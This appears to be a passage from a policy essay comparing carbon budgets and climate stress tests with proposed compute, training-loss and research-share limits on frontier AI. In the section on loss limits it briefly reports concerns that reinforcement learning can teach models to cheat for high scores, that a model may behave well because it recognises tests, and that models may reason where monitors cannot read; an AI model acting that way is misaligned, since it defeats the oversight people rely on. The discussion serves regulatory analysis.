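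The sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, will be harder to meet. The committee finds credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for about three-fifths of the emissions cuts the budget requires. Sales of electric vans are below the planned level, and growth in heat-pump installations in existing homes slowed sharply last year. Britain's 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement is at more immediate risk of being missed, because meeting it would require cutting emissions almost twice as fast as now.

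Courts have enforced the duty to plan. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and others won High Court challenges to two earlier plans for meeting the budgets, which led the government to publish a new plan in October 2025. Since Britain has not yet missed a budget, no court has had to decide what should happen if it does.

Politics is a greater threat to the budgets than litigation. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes her case for repeal. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, has also promised to abandon the 2050 target. In December 2026 the Conservatives began requiring their parliamentary candidates to commit to scrapping it, according to *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026),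 a hostile account.

Bright also reports that Badenoch told the party's 2026 conference that "climate change is real". The party that once strengthened the target can therefore turn against it without rejecting the basic science. The Act restricts how ministers can amend a budget, but one Parliament cannot bind the next, and an ordinary majority can repeal the whole law. At least two general elections will take place before the seventh budget begins. Until Parliament repeals the Act, though, ministers who want to do less have to say so in public and win a vote, which is harder than letting a voluntary target lapse.

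### False precision and postponement

A carbon budget given as a single number is easy to misuse because it is easy to remember. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers based on the annual indicators, gives 130 billion tonnes as the budget for a roughly 50% chance of 1.5 °C. It does not mention the swing of 200 billion tonnes from other gases or give budgets for other likelihoods. A policymaker who read only the briefing could not tell that the uncertainty is larger than the budget itself. Lamboll and colleagues acknowledge that small updates can change the budgets substantially, which makes the budgets difficult to use.

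The uncertainty matters less if every plausible budget leads to the same decision. If global emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero, the total emitted would be 21 billion tonnes times the number of years. A budget of 130 billion tonnes would therefore allow about six years to reach zero. Even the 340 billion tonnes that gives a 17% chance of staying below 1.5 °C would allow only about 16 years, which means net zero by around 2042. For anyone who still wants to stay below 1.5 °C, the choice of budget hardly affects the need to cut emissions as fast as possible now.

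This defence is weaker for 2 °C, where the same calculation gives about 33 years for an 83% chance and 86 years for a 17% chance, so the choice of likelihood largely determines the policy. When a briefing gives governments only one number, that choice has already been made for them. Publishing the whole table with the omitted uncertainties beside it would largely solve the problem and take little effort.

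Postponement is harder to prevent because a budget limits only total emissions. A government can emit more this year, promise to emit less later, and still meet the budget on paper. Carbon removal also tempts it to exceed the total now and promise that the excess will be taken out of the air later. Britain's plan for the sixth budget, for example, relies on engineered removal for 17% of its emission reductions between 2031 and 2037, but the Climate Change Committee finds that the plan lacks detail on how to build up removal that quickly.

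Such promises also carry a physical risk. Forster and colleagues assume that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. This is probably true for small overshoots, but some models suggest that it is less accurate for large ones. A government that greatly exceeds its carbon budget may therefore have to remove more carbon dioxide than the excess it emitted.

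A budget can also make the effect of delay easier to see. For a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C, the world has 860 billion tonnes left, enough for emissions to fall in a straight line to zero over about 41 years. If emissions stayed level for ten years first, 440 billion tonnes would remain, and emissions would then have to fall to zero in about 21 years. A target that names only a distant year doesn't show this, because a country can reach net zero in 2050 after either an early fall or a late one, with very different total emissions.

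Britain's five-year periods limit postponement further, since a government cannot leave all the cuts until 2049 without first breaking several budgets. They do less to stop ministers from setting a strict cap for 2038, taking the credit today and leaving most of the unpopular measures to their successors. The committee partly corrects for this by checking, in its annual reports to Parliament, whether current policies are on course to meet future budgets. In those reports, it identified the gaps in the plan for the sixth budget more than six years before that budget's period begins.

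## Limits on computing power and training loss in AI

A carbon budget works because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming whoever emits it and whenever they do so. If AI development had a quantity like that, governments could cap it and argue about the amount. A suitable quantity would have to pass four tests:

1. It has a stable relation to harm, so the same amount means about the same danger next year as it does now.
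2. People outside the company can measure it.
3. It resists gaming: a company cannot easily change the reading without changing what it builds.
4. It has no easy substitute that would give a company at the cap the same abilities by another route.

Carbon dioxide works fairly well as a quantity to limit, although countries miscount their emissions and other gases also warm the planet. The debate over AI has centred on training compute, which several laws already use, and pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 as a basis for limits.

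### Compute thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model; the developer must publish a report on it and report serious incidents, and one with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
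| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers have similar duties |

Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American think tank AEI.

These laws let developers use as much compute as they like, and the threshold only decides whether extra rules apply. A rough measure is good enough for that, because lawmakers mainly want to leave out universities and small companies. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 of them three months. At two dollars per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

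Compute is an unstable measure of danger because developers keep learning to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations could, after two years, train a model that once needed 36 times as much compute. To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by five-sixths every year, whereas the European Union lowers its cap on industrial emissions by only a few per cent a year.

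Estimates of this drift differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling each year, and a fixed cap would loosen 3.5-fold in two years instead of 36-fold. But they used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, and studied only pretraining. Companies may have found improvements that work only in large models, or that they never published.

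### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. SB 53 also counts that stage, so these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

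Anthropic probably remains covered as a company, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and "most" allows for a few models above it. One commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several Opus models used less.

The gap concerns duties that apply to individual models. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations does not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, however capable the model is. The law would not apply at all to a company that trained only such models. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's essay. The European law has a smaller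 gap, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate models below it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would offset about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or more than three and a half years at Patel and Han's slower rate. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold could burden small developers and favour their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure.

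Lawmakers can protect small companies by adding a threshold for company size, such as research spending, to one for computing power. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. A company's spending also gives some indication of its abilities, independent of any one training run.

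Compute is harder to measure from outside than the visibility of data centres suggests. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them among one large training run, thousands of experiments and serving customers.

Efficient training also makes it easier to hide a training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,200 H100 chips for three months. backslashN writes that most proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and worries that such clusters may soon be too small to track.

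Developers can also get better results by using more computing power to run a model rather than to train it. On many reasoning tests, a model's score rises from about 20% to 80% when it uses 100 times as much computing power to work on its answers. A company could therefore keep a model's training below the threshold and use a lot of computing power to run it.

### Tradable permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would set the cap for each period, and developers would buy and trade permits, as polluters do in the European carbon market. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For example, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for half the operations it used, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would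 need permits for twice the number it used. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

Christoph prefers regulating compute to regulating capability because companies already meter and bill compute, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. But setting the multiplier is subjective too. An evaluator who thinks loss of control is far-fetched and one who thinks it likely would give the same developer different multipliers. The size of the risk would again be in dispute, and large sums of money would depend on the answer.

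Gains in training efficiency are a more basic problem. In the early years of the European carbon market, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. They had time to correct the mistake because a tonne of carbon dioxide still did the same damage when they tightened the cap. If a compute regulator took two years to correct a loose cap, developers could by then use the same amount of compute to train models that once needed up to 36 times as much. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split up their training to stay below the threshold. He presents permits as one layer of regulation among several.

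### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would measure what training achieves instead of how much computing it takes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

To calculate loss, testers take a text that the model did not see in training. They go through it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

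loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability given to the correct one at position *i*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI tests its models on its own software code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 there, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 0.732. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 40%, 47% and 48% for the correct token.

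The main weakness of a limit on compute is that it loosens as training methods improve. A limit on training loss would not loosen in the same way, because a better method lowers loss even if the company uses no more operations. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not reach a ceiling as easily as an exam score does.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Developers would promise not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring,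 which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The first limit could soon become relevant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or in almost a year and a half at the old rate.

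The new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, part of the fall came from catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

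### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining that loss is a good research tool but would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from the essay, as 机器之心 reports them. Ability is the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
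|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI dated the start of faster growth in ability to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The training loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat at the time, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the change.

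In 2026, ability rose as loss fell, but not at a constant rate. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and ability rose by 4.7 points. Between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much, but ability rose by only 2 points. Rounding matters with differences this small, but it cannot fully explain why the two rates differ.

Loss is also easy to game. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, and Kaplan argues that the company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. The company could change how training slows down towards the end, or give the model an objective other than predicting the next token. The model could still become just as useful after reinforcement learning. To lower its score on an index of finished models, by contrast, a company would have to sell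 a worse product or lie about the results.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme case in which a developer builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any test text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might be unable to tell a subtler one from a legitimate change of method.

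Comparing companies raises a simpler difficulty, which is that their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25%. One treats the word as one token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50%, and has a loss of 0.69 per token, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive rule would make them look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would remove most of the problem, but each company currently uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

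Kaplan also objects that a limit could make AI more dangerous. A company that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by cheating. Anthropic tested four models that went through the later stages of training together, and the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

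Kaplan acknowledges that four models are limited evidence. Fable 5.2 also recognised tests most often, so it may have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it out where current monitors could read it. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well and judges that limiting pretraining alone would be riskier, but the published data are not enough to show whether that judgement is correct.

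### Limiting research instead of models

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They would welcome a limit on training loss but prefer other measures. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. They also warn of an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods but can't use them in larger models because of the limit. Progress would then jump if someone stole the methods, broke the agreement or relaxed the rule.

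Still, they argue that a temporary delay has value and that companies could extend an incomplete standard later. This answers the complaint that the proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, but it does not fully answer Kaplan, whose essay appeared two days later. If a limit would immediately push companies towards riskier training, a promise to extend the standard later offers little protection.

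The project's preferred alternative restricts the resources for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They accept that determined cheaters could defeat simple logs, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

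A limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes to research would slow both the discovery of new methods and their use, so a smaller overhang of unused methods would build up. The computing power released from research could create another overhang, because the company could switch it back. The limit would also loosen as the company's total computing power grew. After 3.3-fold growth, 20% of the total would provide as much for research as 66% did before.

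Companies could also relabel capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a deliberately overinclusive definition, because counting harmless work as capabilities research does less damage than missing actual capabilities research. They want to exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop those exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge.

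From April 2027, SB 27 would cap the percentage of a large developer's compute that goes to frontier research and make the developer wait before using a new model for that research. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that it could also allow absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. To set those limits, officials would need a measure of capability they could defend in court.

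### What a capability budget would need

Scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide because TCRE, the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, stays roughly constant over time, although its exact value is uncertain. An AI equivalent would measure how much each unit of some input adds to a system's dangerous abilities. Researchers would have to make three discoveries before they could calculate it.

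Researchers would need a conversion rate from compute to ability that stays the same when methods change. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular tests improves with the training budget. This is encouraging, but the law holds for a fixed ratio of training text to model size. AI companies also spend billions changing the relation between compute and ability, whereas the physics that climate scientists rely on stays the same from one decade to the next.

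They would also need a way to add up what different companies do. Countries' emissions can be added together because warming depends on the total. But ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶, though the total is the same. A capability limit might therefore have to apply to each model, as a speed limit applies to each car, rather than to a total divided among companies.

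Finally, someone would have to connect ability to harm. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out after OpenAI published its figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki also lists the unknown minimum loss as a difficulty with the proposal. No model can predict text perfectly, because people could have written something else. Researchers do not know how close current models are to the minimum, so they cannot say how much more ability models could gain as loss falls.

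Until then, several weak measures used together can make up for one another's gaps. Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add ability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would also test unreleased models. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much AI speeds up AI research, and to progress in monitoring, as to ability scores.

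If extra scrutiny began only when a company had crossed every threshold, the company could avoid it by gaming just one measure. If crossing any one threshold were enough, the company would have to keep its spending, training compute, loss and test scores all within their limits, which is difficult while building a frontier model. This second rule would produce more false alarms, so it suits less burdensome responses, such as an inspection or a report. In the earlier case, o3 would not have triggered a loss limit of 0.89, but it would have crossed an ability threshold of 145.

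## Scenario reporting and stress tests

A government can prepare for a bad future by estimating what institutions would lose in it. This requires much less agreement than capping emissions or computing power, where the government has to choose an amount. American regulators used this approach in early 2009, when economists disagreed about how deep the recession would be. They prescribed a scenario worse than most forecasts and estimated that the 19 largest banks would lose about $600 billion in it over two years. Nobody had to agree on how probable the scenario was. Ten of the banks had to raise a total of roughly $75 billion in capital. Unemployment in 2009 averaged 9.3%, above the 8.9% regulators had assumed in the scenario.

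This stress test led to action because any bank that fell short had to raise capital. Regulators have since used scenarios for climate change and are beginning to use them for AI, but a poor result usually carries no such requirement.

### How researchers build climate scenarios

The work has four steps:

1. Researchers write storylines about population, technology and politics. The current set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), has five, ranging from a shift to sustainability to rapid growth on fossil fuels.
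2. Economic models turn each storyline into emissions, with or without climate policy.
3. Climate models turn the emissions into temperatures and rainfall.
4. Economists apply a damage function, a simplified formula that converts changes in the climate into lost output.

The label SSP2-4.5, for example, means the second storyline with enough greenhouse gas to trap an extra 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100.

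The choice of scenario matters more for long-run temperature projections than for near-term projections of small areas. Somaiya and Holden (2026) explain in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?* that random variation dominates near-term projections for small areas, while differences between scenarios and between climate models dominate over the long run.

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the scientists had. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, including how they respond to the scenarios. Assigning a probability to the highest emissions would require forecasting whether governments will heed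 the warning.

Both sides had a point, but anyone deciding how much to spend on a flood barrier needs at least a rough probability. Many researchers also came to treat one extreme scenario as the expected future, as Schneider had feared.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

That scenario was RCP8.5, the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It combined a large population and slow technical progress with a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Its developers placed it near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual". It was also convenient for modellers because strong warming stands out from natural variation.

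Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this label was misleading. They estimated that policies at the time would lead to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. That match is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020 and the coal boom assumed in RCP8.5 was supposed to come later. Their case for using RCP8.5 to study risks up to mid-century was stronger, since people planning buildings and farms often look no further ahead.

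The newest scenario framework, published in 2026, largely settles the argument about the label. Somaiya and Holden report that its developers found SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of climate policy, the cost of renewable energy and recent trends in emissions. The framework still includes a high-emission scenario, but one the developers consider plausible. They also found that many of the older low-emission pathways no longer fit, because emissions have not fallen as those pathways assumed.

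When the developers exclude a scenario as implausible, they make a rough judgement of probability, which takes them part of the way towards Schneider's position. They do not rank the scenarios they keep. Extreme warming is still possible without the highest emissions. If warming scales with TCRE, emissions that would cause 3 °C at the central estimate of TCRE would cause about 4.2 °C at the top of its range.

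### From company reports to bank losses

In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up a task force on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Its voluntary recommendations, published in 2017, asked companies to describe how their strategy would hold up in several climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2 °C or less.

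IFRS S2, a reporting standard issued in 2023, turned the recommendations into rules that countries can write into law. A company must use scenario analysis to assess its resilience and disclose which scenarios it used, where they came from and whether any matched the latest international climate agreement. But the company chooses the scenarios, does not have to give their probabilities, and may use a simpler method if it has few resources. Two oil companies can therefore both comply while testing themselves against different scenarios, which can leave investors unable to compare their results.

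The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, offers a common set of climate scenarios. They cover "transition risk", the cost of moving away from fossil fuels, and "physical risk", the damage from warming. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists supervisors that have based stress tests on these scenarios, including the European Central Bank and the authorities in Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan.

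The Bank of England also used them in an exercise it began in June 2021 with Britain's largest banks and insurers. It prescribed three scenarios, each lasting 30 years.

| Scenario | Climate policy | Warming at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early action | Tightens steadily from 2021 | 1.8 °C |
| Late action | Starts abruptly in 2031 | 1.8 °C |
| No additional action | Stays as it was | 3.3 °C |

The world is unlikely to warm by 3.3 °C by 2050, but the Bank brought forward damage from later in the century so that firms would have to consider it.

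The Bank published the results in May 2022. Banks' projected credit losses were about 30% higher under late action than under early action. Insurers expected that, with no additional action, average annual losses from insured damage would rise by about 50% in Britain and 70% in the United States. Overall, the Bank estimated that climate losses could reduce annual profits by 10–15% on average. It concluded that firms could probably bear the cost of an orderly transition, but stressed that the estimates were uncertain. It did not use them to set capital requirements, so a bank with large projected losses did not have to raise capital the way the American banks did in 2009.

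### A damage estimate that failed

A supervisor can prescribe the warming in a scenario, but someone still has to estimate what that warming would cost. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that world income would be 19% lower by 2049 than it would be without climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year.

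The researchers used economic data from regions within countries and included the effects of rainfall and daily temperature swings as well as average temperature. They also let a climate shock affect growth for up to ten years. How long the effects are assumed to last greatly affects the estimated loss. If a hot year reduces output by 0.5% and the economy recovers fully the next year, output after 25 hot years is 0.5% lower than it would have been without them. If the economy never recovers, output is about 12% lower.

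In November 2024 the NGFS adopted the study's damage function for its long-term scenarios (NGFS 2024). The estimated loss of world output in 2050 rose from 5% to 15% under current policies, and from 2% to 7% if the world reached net zero by 2050. The new damage function and some smaller updates added 10 percentage points to the estimated loss under current policies, more than the 8-point difference between current policies and net zero in the new estimates.

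NGFS warned that the estimates had a wide confidence interval and left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. It also revealed that it had deliberately used adverse assumptions in its earlier scenarios because the old damage function probably underestimated losses. The estimates that users received therefore already included a decision about how cautious to be, as with expert 5 in the earthquake studies.

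Two critiques appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. In the first, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. Environmental Health News' *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that the data showed the country's economy collapsing by 90% in 2000 and rebounding by 90% a decade later. Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%.

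PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the authors' institute, attributes the error to currency conversion. The figures for 1995–1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect local prices, which created a false jump when a different data source took over in 2000. One small country could have such influence because standard regression squares deviations, which gives a false change of 90 points as much weight as 900 ordinary changes of three points.

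In the second critique, Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute raised a separate problem, that the study had treated regions as more independent than they were. If 1,600 regions move together in groups of 16, for example, they provide only about 100 independent observations, and the true standard error is four times the naive estimate. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

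Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km. Their central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Kotz said the new method made the estimates more robust, according to the Daily Herald. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that it still did not account for correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

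The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were "too substantial for a correction", and planned to submit a new version. The revised central estimate does not validate the original, because the result depends heavily on technical choices about which competent economists disagree. Dropping one country gives 6%, while correcting its data and changing the controls gives 17%.

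NGFS (2025) had added a warning to its website in August. On the day of the retraction, it told users to take the news into account and said that its short-term scenarios and the estimates that cover only transition risk did not depend on the paper. It announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method by the end of 2026. In late October 2026, NGFS listed no new long-term scenarios among its publications.

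Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to act after learning of the flaws. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* presents the episode as evidence that open research works, because outsiders could inspect the data and find the mistake. That openness is an advantage over the private models many financial firms buy. But the central banks had already built the estimate into their scenarios.

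The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends using a pool of damage estimates instead of a single study. A pool would have limited the effect of one bad dataset, but simply averaging the estimates would not be enough because they measure different things. One common method leaves out deaths from climate change, and another leaves out effects on economic growth. Supervisors could instead show losses under several damage functions side by side, much as the seismic procedure keeps every defensible model as a branch.

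The results would vary widely. When Somaiya and Holden fed the full range of plausible temperatures into one damage function, losses ranged from zero to 7% of output. In that function, warming lowers the level of output. In others, it permanently slows growth or causes occasional catastrophes, and economists have not agreed on which is right. Somaiya and Holden conclude that estimating the economic damage from a given climate adds more uncertainty than predicting the climate itself.

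### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Companies have been slow to report everything the 2017 task force asked for. In its final progress report, the task force found that 58% of the companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, but only 4% made all 11. Julia Bingler and colleagues analysed reports from companies that publicly supported the task force and called the support mostly "cheap talk", because the companies tended to report the less important information.

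Other disclosure rules have had measurable effects. From 2016 France required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report on their climate risks. Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen found that these investors reduced their holdings in fossil-fuel companies by about 40% compared with investors the law did not cover. Benedikt Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and found that these companies' emissions fell by about 8% compared with similar European companies.

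The British result is the better evidence of an effect on the climate, because when an investor sells a bond, someone else buys it and the borrower may emit as much as before. Investors and campaigners can rank companies by their emissions figures but not by scenarios that each company chooses for itself, so the success of emissions reporting is only weak support for scenario reporting.

### Three paths for AI to 2030

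The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes three broad paths for AI capabilities up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because developers run short of data or electricity. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. These paths draw on the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which describes four because it separates a stall from a slowdown. Both publications treat every path as plausible and assign no probabilities.

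Evidence from later in 2026 fits acceleration best. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that has already begun. Progress could still slow before 2030.

Each path also covers a wide range of outcomes, so two officials could agree that progress will continue and still prepare for very different systems. METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026. If "continuing" means that this horizon doubles every seven months, models at the start of 2030 will complete tasks that take a person about eight months. If it means doubling every four months, they will complete tasks that take a person more than 19 years.

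The paths also describe only what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes AI's capabilities from its deployment and from how it transforms society. An AI system that can do an accountant's job has no effect on accountants until firms use it, and the effect then depends on whether demand for accounting grows.

### What a scenario leaves undecided

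*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, ranging from a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant, to a rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast the American economy with and without assuming a particular scenario.

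On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, they expected 3.5% in the rapid scenario, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%.

To find out why the forecasts varied, Karger and colleagues split their variance, a measure of spread, into parts. For growth *Y* and scenario *S*,

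Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*S*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*S*]).

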